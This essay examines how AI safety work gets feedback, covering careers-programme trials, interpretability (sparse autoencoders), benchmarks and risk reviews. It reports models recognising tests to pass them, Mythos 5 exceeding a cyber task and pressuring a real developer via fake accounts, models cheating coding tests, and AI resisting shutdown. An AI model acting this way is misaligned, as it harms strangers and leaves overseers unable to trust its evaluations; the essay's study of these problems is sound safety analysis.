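Organisers can learn about what would have happened without their programme by choosing participants at random. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find jobs in animal advocacy, did this to test a careers call of about an hour and an online course of about nine weeks. It registered its plans in advance. For the call, it invited 68 of 134 applicants and spoke to 62. For the course, it invited 161 of 321 applicants. Of the 161 people it invited, 120 completed at least a tenth of the course and 42 completed all of it. The charity emailed everyone else to apologise that it could not offer them the service.

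Six months after applying, people in both groups answered questions about their attitudes, their career plans, the steps they had taken and the impact they expected to have. Those invited to a call had taken more steps. For example, about one in ten more had found a new role they thought would help them help animals. Those invited to the course had changed their career plans more, with about two in ten more reporting small changes to their long-term plans. Neither service had much effect on attitudes.

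These results are weaker than they look because many people, particularly in the control groups, did not answer the second survey. People who had a helpful call may be more willing to fill in a form. If so, the treatment and control respondents are not comparable, even though the charity assigned applicants at random. The research group Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. In a comment, David Reinstein, who had advised on the project, doubted that anyone could be confident the services had worked. The charity called its results tentative evidence of positive effects.

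It also compared the two groups without relying on anyone to fill in a form, by looking up people's jobs on LinkedIn between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied. It found the results promising, but admitted that classifying jobs was subjective and that most people would need longer to act on a new plan. Reinstein thought the LinkedIn comparison was the most useful approach to pursue, preferably with a rater who did not know which people had received the service.

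By November 2022, Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) was estimating the effect of its course mainly by interviewing participants who had since found jobs. It used a unit roughly equal to a top candidate appearing out of nowhere and taking an average job at an animal charity, and credited the course with five units so far. Interviews can capture details that a trial misses, but the charity again has to ask people to imagine how their lives would have gone without its help.

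AI safety programmes could run better trials than these, but they would need many participants. Suppose 30% of applicants would find a job in the field anyway and a course raises that to 40%. The organisers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 67 in each, as in the trial of careers calls, the chance would be about 23%. BlueDot could manage a large enough trial because it trains thousands of people a year, but the engineer could not with twenty students a year.

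Thomas-Walters proposes a cheaper method for programmes that reject most applicants. Many of these programmes score applications, and the people just above the cut-off are probably very similar to those just below it. A programme could compare how many people in each group work full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. It could do this today for people who applied years ago, if it has a proper legal basis for using their data. Most cohorts are too small for this comparison, so Thomas-Walters suggests that programmes pool their results.

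Both designs can count jobs that graduates took from other applicants as a gain for the field, and adding participants would not fix this. Imagine 100 vacancies in the field and two equal groups of applicants, only one of which takes a course. If the course makes its graduates more attractive to employers, they might get 60 of the jobs and the others 40. The organisers would report 20 extra placements, but the field would have filled 100 jobs either way. The benefit would be whatever employers gained by hiring better people, and measuring that would require asking the employers.

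Averages can also hide the results that matter most. 80,000 Hours believes the best people in the field achieve far more than their peers, and if so, most of a fellowship's value may come from one or two people in each cohort. Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Even a trial with several hundred people could not reliably show whether a fellowship raises the chance of founding such an organisation from one in 200 to one in 100. So the engineer could hope to learn from a large joint trial, in perhaps two years, whether courses like hers get people into jobs. The result would be much better evidence than her students' ratings, though it would still only be about jobs.

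### Did movement building help to create the AI companies?

Trials of this kind would not have measured what may be movement building's largest effect. A commenter on Bergal's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came, loosely speaking, from efforts to get people to take existential risk seriously, but was unsure whether to count the companies as a result of those efforts. Anyone who does, the commenter wrote, should conclude that capacity-building "has probably been strongly net negative to date". The harm would be bringing powerful AI closer before anyone knows how to control it.

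Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this plausible but far from obvious. He replied that if the costs include everything that followed from early movement building, the benefits must too. Those benefits include a community that has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and people now turn to it when they want to know what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding AI up. Someone else argued in reply that without the movement, AI would have arrived only slightly later and people would have been less prepared for it. They also expected new programmes to speed up AI progress very little, since so much money and talent now enters the industry for other reasons.

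Habryka's rule is fair. Critics who blame movement builders for OpenAI must also count the safety researchers those builders recruited, and if 80,000 Hours credits fieldbuilding with helping to bring about government AI safety institutes and international summits, it must count the AI companies too. But more than fifteen years after DeepMind began in 2010, well-informed people still disagree about whether the overall effect was good or bad, because each side has to imagine a world in which hardly anyone had worried about AI back then, and they imagine different ones.

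That disagreement affects how an organiser should read her faster signals, because a rising number of placements could be bad news if some recruits go on to make AI more dangerous. The MATS commenter who gave the ratio of eight to one was not worried by it. He or she estimated that one new safety researcher of median ability offsets about a hundred new capabilities researchers, or perhaps ten. At either rate, the alumni would do far more good than harm. But the rate is a personal estimate, and a single graduate who founds a leading AI company could outweigh all the others.

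Habryka believes that people can tell good programmes from bad ones in advance, and offered to register predictions about which types would turn out well. In short, Habryka's test is whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to positions where their main incentive is to help people understand what is happening. An organiser could apply this test to her graduates within a year of the course, but it would help her run better courses only if Habryka is right about which jobs do harm.

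## Do good experimental results show that risk has fallen?

In the laboratory job, the engineer would find out much sooner whether something had worked. Suppose she builds a detector for models that hide things from their overseers. She can test it on models her colleagues have trained to hide things and know within a week how many it caught. She still won't know whether the detector makes a catastrophe less likely, because that depends on whether dangerous models would resemble the ones her colleagues trained and whether anyone would act on the alarm.

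Researchers can often find out how a method performed on a test within hours or weeks, which is a large part of why research seems to have better feedback than recruitment. But a field can run quick tests for a long time without learning whether its main tool is useful, as happened with sparse autoencoders.

### Sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. The obvious parts to study are neurons, units that each output a single number, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron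 belongs to many patterns.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It takes a list x of the first network's internal activity, converts it into a longer list f in which almost every entry is zero, and then uses f to build a copy of the original, x̂. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

The first term is the error in the copy. The rest is a penalty for using many entries at once, and λ sets its weight. Researchers call each entry of f a feature and hope it represents one concept that a person can recognise.

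*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), published on 4 October, set off a wave of this work. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls the excitement when researchers found a feature representing God in a toy model with 512 neurons. Some people hoped that a larger version would let them trace the circuits a model uses for moral reasoning, and tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

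Feedback was quick because anyone with a new design could train it and measure how accurate its copies were and how few features it used. But nobody had a list of a network's true concepts to compare the features with. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that their designs at Google DeepMind reduced the error for a given number of features, but that they did not know what a lower error meant if it was still above zero. They feel that they learned little in the first six months after Anthropic's paper about whether autoencoders could make networks readable.

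In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which tested autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in people's requests to a chatbot. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some of which included jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into dropping its refusals) that were not in the training data. They compared these detectors with a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up the network's raw activity using weights learned from labelled examples.

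The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even its training examples. A detector using about twenty features could fit them, but was distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders helped the team spot quirks in its data, such as prompts from one source ending in brackets. Smith and colleagues decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority and suspected that the field had over-invested in it. Smith's co-authors included Rohin Shah, who nine years earlier had worried about meta charities that pursue whatever they can count.

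Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a similar disappointment. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes several uses for which autoencoders looked promising, but simpler methods did about as well. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers admit that they were "initially tricked by promising results" until they tried hard to find a strong competing method. Their project shared some authors with that of Smith and colleagues, including Neel Nanda, so the two are not fully independent. But Smith and colleagues also cite other groups' negative results on using autoencoders to steer models and to make them forget things.

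The correction therefore took about a year and a half from Anthropic's paper. Some of that time was unavoidable, because researchers had to build good autoencoders before they could compare them fairly with anything. The rest was lost because they chose the wrong measure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) reported a stricter test 28 months after Anthropic's paper, using artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of these features, although their copies of the data accounted for about 71% of its variation. A researcher who judged the autoencoders only by these copies would have thought the designs were working well.

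### Testing interpretability on proxy tasks

Nanda and colleagues concluded from their mistake that a project should start from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then find a proxy task on today's models that gives objective feedback on progress towards it. Internet companies can eventually measure their north stars, but Nanda and colleagues think that safety researchers can rarely study theirs directly, because it usually concerns future models. They judge a proxy task by whether success on it would make the researchers believe they had got closer to the North Star.

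In one of their examples, a game with a known answer, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. If they find it using a method, that shows the method can reveal something about a model that its users did not already know. Copy accuracy does not meet the criterion, because a more accurate copy might not help anyone discover anything. The team aims to explore for about two weeks, then look for a proxy task that could validate what it has found, and move on if there is none.

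They also warn that a proxy task can mislead people who optimise for it too hard. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and still miss any model that deceives more carefully. So they advise researchers to keep asking how a method might do well on the proxy without advancing the goal. The advice is sensible, but following it requires a judgement about future models that no current test can check.

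By then, Nanda had given up on the field's most ambitious goal. He told Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in an interview that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The 2025 essay is more cautious about what others should do. It describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not rule out that time and money could make it work.

### The return to single neurons

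In 2026, some researchers began to doubt the reason for building autoencoders. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that ordinary neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to produce the original evidence that neurons were tangled, and now argued that he and others had misread it.

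Cammarata now says the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. Another famous example was a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019 and published in 2020, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there and reading it back later. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads it back, and that he knows of no other published circuit with a similar structure.

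Cammarata counts the positive and negative directions of a neuron's output separately. In preliminary audits of one language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of these directions have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The figures come from different models and tools, and he says the share depends on where one sets the threshold for weak activity and on what one counts as a single thing.

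*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who thought the post was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work.

More evidence arrived within weeks. On 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reported that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the expert layers of one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. On 23 November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

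In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published the same day, Shone and Dunlap also gave neurons the kind of practical test that autoencoders had done badly on. They found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, without needing any training. This comparison with strong competitors came within two months of Cammarata's essay, whereas autoencoder researchers had needed about eighteen months to produce one.

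On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenged Goodfire's figures on sparsity, pointing out that they came from a single model, and reported a similar test on 23. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, which supports the claim that activity is sparse. But the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, so anyone hoping to read the neurons one by one has more to read in a large model, even if each neuron is clear.

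These few weeks are good evidence for the view that researchers correct their mistakes quickly. An unknown author could test Goodfire's claim in 18 days because the company had stated exactly what it did. The older belief lasted much longer. If Cammarata is right, researchers misread their standard example for about six years and spent three of those years building tools for a problem that mostly didn't exist. If he is wrong, researchers may be making a new mistake now. Either way, the error mostly wastes researchers' time.

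None of this shows whether interpretability has made anyone safer. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to fully explain networks and towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. This change brings the team's work closer to its goal, but the team still has to decide how to tell whether a model has become safer.

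### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers usually use benchmark scores to judge whether risk has fallen. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues studied what these scores measure. They gave each of dozens of language models a capability score that combined its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with the capability scores.

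Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so differences in capability account for roughly 64% of the variation in how models rank on it. The correlation was much weaker for benchmarks of social bias, and more capable models looked less safe on tests of dangerous knowledge about weapons. The study's title, "Safetywashing," refers to the danger that a company could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

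If an engineer changes a training procedure and the new model is also larger, a better score on a test like TruthfulQA may be due entirely to the model's size. She can reduce this problem by using a comparison model of the same size. A correlation between benchmark scores and general capability does not make the benchmark worthless, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better whatever the reason. A low correlation does not make a benchmark valid either, because a test unrelated to capability could also be unrelated to catastrophe.

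Later work found that capability can raise a safety score more directly, by helping a model recognise when it is being tested. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers altered its internal activity to suppress this awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They derived the alteration from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

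Quick feedback worked here, because Anthropic caught the error in an audit before it released the model. But the researchers noticed the error partly because a score of zero was surprising. If the rate had dropped from 10% to 6% for the same reason, they might have credited their training. The 8% is also an imperfect measure, since Nanda and colleagues say the alteration only partly removed the problem. They add that it is hard to check whether such an alteration reveals how the model would really behave or produces new behaviour as a side effect.

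### Feedback that is unsafe to collect

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers, contrasts AI with car safety, where a test crash gives a good indication of what happens in a real one, and a defect that slips through usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. An AI system could behave well only because it knows that people are watching and can still shut it down. Testing how it behaves when it can prevent a shutdown would require giving it that power.

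*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), written for colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this as a trade-off between directness and safety. A drug developer can test a new drug on a patient, which is direct but may kill the patient, or in a petri dish, which is safe but may not predict what happens in a person. A company that wants AI to make money has some options that are both fairly direct and fairly safe, because it can try a system, look at the profits and absorb a loss. Alignment researchers cannot release a misaligned superintelligence and adjust the training after the catastrophe.

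Griffin regards the existence of safe and fairly direct tests for alignment as a central open question. The game with hidden goals is one candidate. It has a known answer and harms nobody, but it tests only how well people find goals that other people planted.

AISI faced the trade-off in July 2026, when it tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model internet access, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports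 that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

The institute learned something important about the model, but the test also harmed strangers. Its cyber tests no longer include internet access by default, which makes them safer but probably also a little less informative about how a model behaves when the targets are real.

### Tasks that people judge badly

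If researchers cannot measure the true outcome, they have to judge what the proxies mean. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., AISI, May 2026) argues that people make this judgement badly and err in a consistent direction. The paper is mainly about handing alignment research to AI systems, but it says that human research contains the same kind of error.

They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. They worry about fuzzy tasks for which human judgement is "systematically flawed", so that asking more people does not help. One is deciding how much a test result reveals about a model's behaviour in situations where it could do serious harm. Another is combining many results into a single estimate of risk when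 the results share assumptions.

A simple calculation shows how much shared assumptions can matter. Someone starts with even odds that a model is deceptive, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims. Ten studies then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is honest. If the studies are independent, their combined evidence favors honesty by 1,024 to 1, and the probability of deception falls to about 0.1%. But all ten studies might rely on the same assumption about how models work. If that assumption has a one-in-ten chance of being false, and a deceptive model would then produce the same ten results as readily as an honest one, the combined ratio is only about 10 to 1 and the probability of deception is about 9%. Every study may still have been done well, and a careful reviewer of any one of them might find nothing wrong.

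Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has progressed despite plenty of bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light, and they gave it up after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Being wrong for decades did little harm in that case, but an AI company that wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

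The history of autoencoders fits both halves of this argument. Researchers misjudged what a proxy meant, and later experiments exposed the mistake. They had time for those experiments because a disappointing interpretability tool does not endanger anyone unless somebody relies on it. The argument is weaker if AI improves in small steps and researchers can see each new model's problems while it is still too weak to do great harm. Bowkis and colleagues say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that this is becoming less reliable, as Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

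### A finding of low risk

Companies already have to produce overall estimates of this kind. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed, among other things, the danger of misaligned models causing a catastrophe. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably contain much of the remaining danger. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

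Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess, published on 20 October, was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July had been low. But their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

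The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, though it redacted nothing. More access might have made them more or less confident in the alignment training. Their review is still close to the best available answer to whether the risk was low, and they give almost no credit to the kind of work the engineer would be doing. If a model is harmless because it is weak, the catastrophe would not have happened even without her detector.

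This reassurance also weakens as models become more capable, because a safety argument then has to rest more on alignment and safeguards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR found the evidence in that area thin. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

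### Does a fall in measured misbehaviour count?

Optimists can object that this sets the standard of proof too high. Researchers now measure misbehaviour directly in models capable of it, which they could not do when *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compared studying AI safety to studying human medicine on mice. If newer models misbehave less, that should be some evidence that risk has fallen.

XenoSpectrum reports that, in the inquiry into the AISI incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. Both accepted the improvement, which is real and quick feedback, but they disagreed about whether it came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

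A good audit result is less reassuring the more often a dangerous model would detect the audit. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a safe model passes the audit 90% of the time. A dangerous model passes 30% of the time if it doesn't detect the audit, and always passes if it does.

| How often a dangerous model notices the audit | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
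|---|---|
| Never | 8% |
| Half the time | 15% |
| Always | 22% |

In the first two rows, the optimist is right that passing is good news, though not very good news in the second. In the last row, passing makes danger slightly more likely, because safe models sometimes fail and dangerous ones never do. The numbers are invented, but they show why an optimist needs evidence that misbehaviour fell in tests that a dangerous model would often fail.

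The results from Sonnet 4.5 suggest one way to tell whether a model has improved or is only better at pretending. If researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested and misbehaviour still falls from one model to the next, pretence is a less likely explanation. An optimist can also point out that much of the misbehaviour is too clumsy to be careful deception. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. A training method that halved that figure would make the model more trustworthy for its users, whatever its effect on the risk of catastrophe.

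Sceptics cannot simply dismiss bad results as play-acting. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

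Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a model with dangerous aims would have a reason to behave well and usually no reason to behave badly. A small test can also miss violations by chance. If a successor to Mythos 5 had gone through the same 43 runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still plausibly have been as high as one in fifteen.

### Did training on human feedback reduce the risk?

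Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the most widely used alignment method and the hardest to assess. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The method worked very well in its own tests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

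Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended its effect on risk in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He did not think it solved alignment, because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. But most of the more ambitious methods he hoped for also needed models to learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 many researchers thought even the simple version was impractical. He argued that showing it worked let people move on to the harder problems.

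The main objection to training with human feedback was that it made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano thought this effect was small, because training on examples written by people worked nearly as well and companies would soon have adopted human feedback anyway. He added that holding the method back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more sudden change. In the comments, Oliver Habryka asked how this fitted with the sudden popularity of ChatGPT, which seemed to him to differ from GPT-3 in little besides human feedback. Christiano replied that the bigger differences were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation and had made it easy for anyone to try.

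The 2022 experiment does not settle this. It shows that the complete training procedure helped users more than a hundredfold increase in model size, which supports Habryka's view. But the procedure also included training on answers written by people, so the comparison with GPT-3 does not show how much of the gain came from human feedback. Christiano can still argue that most of the gain would have happened without that feedback.

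A separate worry is that the method teaches models to satisfy their judges. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left in an AI system trained on human approval will tend to be the ones people fail to notice. The training could then reduce the misbehaviour seen in tests and make the rest harder to find. Christiano himself warned against treating progress with human feedback as progress in alignment, and thought research on it deserved credit only where it addressed real alignment problems.

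People who accept every experimental result about human feedback can still disagree about whether it made the world safer. To settle the question, they would need to know when companies would have adopted the method without the safety researchers, how much sooner ChatGPT arrived because of their work, and what the field would have worked on instead. Critics and defenders of movement building need the same kind of information to decide whether its early recruits did more good than harm by helping to found the AI companies.

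## What corrects conceptual research when nothing can be tested?

People who study human feedback can train a model with it and ask users which answers they prefer. But much conceptual research is about AI systems that nobody has built, so there is nothing to train. Some researchers write definitions, such as what it would mean for a machine to hold reasonable beliefs about a calculation it has not had time to finish. Others prove theorems about idealised reasoners, propose ways to train or supervise future systems, or write threat models, which explain how an AI system might cause a catastrophe.

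Sometimes an argument is enough to show that conceptual research is wrong. An AI system with goals may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called utility indifference, which means designing the system's goals so that it expects neither to gain nor to lose anything if someone presses the off switch. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) quotes an email in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that Armstrong's original version "completely failed to work". Yudkowsky and another colleague had noticed this without building anything. He still counted the proposal as a lot of progress, because anyone who had studied it would know that the off switch was an unsolved problem. Judging early work by that standard is reasonable, but it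 makes failure hard to recognise.

### A correct theorem may not matter

A proof can show that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions will fit any AI system people build or whether knowing the theorem would make that system safer.

In April 2016, Scott Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of MIRI released a paper about slow feedback. They considered a forecaster who must predict the results of computations that take longer and longer to run. If the answer to question n arrives eⁿ steps late, the forecaster will have seen only 13 answers after a million steps. With so few answers, no method can reliably identify the best of several prediction rules. They proved the weaker result that, under some further conditions, an algorithm can eventually predict as well as one of the rules if that rule already makes the best possible use of the available information.

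In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert found gaps in the proof of this paper's main theorem. For example, the paper asserted without proof that a certain sequence was a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the one before. The expert concluded that nobody could yet be sure the results were valid, but suspected the proof could be repaired. Soares had said beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted a note confirming that the sequence was a Markov chain. The exchange was over by September, five months after the paper came out.

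The same expert also raised an objection that fixing the proof could not answer. The paper was meant to help explain how to reason with limited computing power, but its algorithm could use unlimited computing power, which the expert called "rather intriguing if not self-defeating". When another reviewer complained that a related algorithm was hopelessly slow, Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that even a very slow one was progress because existing theories of ideal reasoning described methods no computer could ever run. He and the reviewers agreed about how slow the algorithms were but disagreed about whether that mattered.

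As of 2026, AI systems can write proofs of hard theorems, and programs called proof checkers can verify every step. A theorist with these tools may discover a gap like the one in MIRI's paper within days, without needing to find a patient expert. But a proof checker doesn't test whether a theorem about unlimited computing power is useful to people whose computers have limits. Faster proofs may make it harder to keep up with that question, because the same few people will have many more correct theorems to judge.

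### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and for several years mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of AI. In 2013 it turned to technical research, most of it on "agent foundations", the attempt to describe in principle how an agent should reason and make decisions. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had to decide how much of this research to fund. It found the research especially difficult to evaluate, so it set up a fairly extensive review.

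MIRI chose five recent results it considered noteworthy. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the papers, with two advisers reading each one. The foundation also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a staff member at the foundation, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, especially its relevance to safe AI. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

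The foundation published reviews of three of the papers.

| Subject of the paper | Outside experts on the result | Advisers on its promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| A logical system that can reason about its own proofs | An important milestone; about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately | "Fairly typical" (one adviser); "less promising than usual" (another) |
| Probabilities for mathematical statements | Theorems seem correct, but of doubtful use | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
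| Learning from ever later feedback | Gaps in the proof; adds very little to existing knowledge | One or other of the same two ratings |

The experts disagreed about how hard the work was. One thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher could reproduce the results of the paper on late feedback in a couple of weeks, while another thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. They agreed more about safety. Both reviewers of the paper on self-referential proofs doubted that practical AI systems would ever face the problem it addressed, though one still rated it as highly as other safety research, since most of that was speculative too.

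Hardly anyone was in a position to judge a paper as a whole. The two advisers who assessed the first paper's relevance to safety both said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. The outside experts were qualified, but the foundation asked them whether the results improved the understanding of reasoning, not whether they reduced the risk from AI.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and tentatively concluded that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research. Its advisers compared the output they reviewed to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading systems use deep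 learning, so the advisers seem to have worried about the right possibility. This is about the closest their verdict has come to being tested, but it mostly tests their foresight about AI rather than their assessment of MIRI's research.

Before the reviews came in, Soares put the chance of outside experts judging the paper on late feedback "good" at 8%, "meh" at 57% and "bad" at 35%. MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, good and bad research would have received similar reviews, and the reviews should not have changed anyone's mind much. The foundation acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative.

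Soares accepted many of the criticisms, including nearly everything in one of the most dismissive reviews. He traced most of the remaining disagreement to two beliefs that the papers did not test: that it would be very hard to align AI systems smarter than people without a principled understanding of how those systems reason, and that basic research could influence which kind of powerful AI came first. He also said that MIRI chose its problems partly on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to pass on. He hoped these intuitions would become easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving the problems or failing to.

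Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering a two-year grant of $1.5 million a year. Several of its reasons for making any grant had little to do with the theorems. MIRI might bring more technical people into the field, it had drawn attention to the alignment problem early, and it had helped other researchers and organisations get started. These are benefits of movement building, so the case for funding a research group rested partly on the kind of work that, according to the feedback-loop objection, people should do less of.

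### One favourable opinion

A year later, the foundation more than doubled its support. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a highly regarded machine learning researcher. The foundation had also made more AI safety grants by then and was less worried that a large one would look like an endorsement.

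Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. For example, nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, so it seems sensible to give a one-in-ten chance that it is 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit is already fixed and the probability has to be 0 or 1. MIRI considered logical induction its best recent result, and it was one of the five in the 2016 review. But no outside expert reviewed it then, because it was unpublished and MIRI had asked the foundation to keep it confidential. Two of the papers the experts reviewed were steps towards it, and Soares agreed that neither was particularly compelling on its own.

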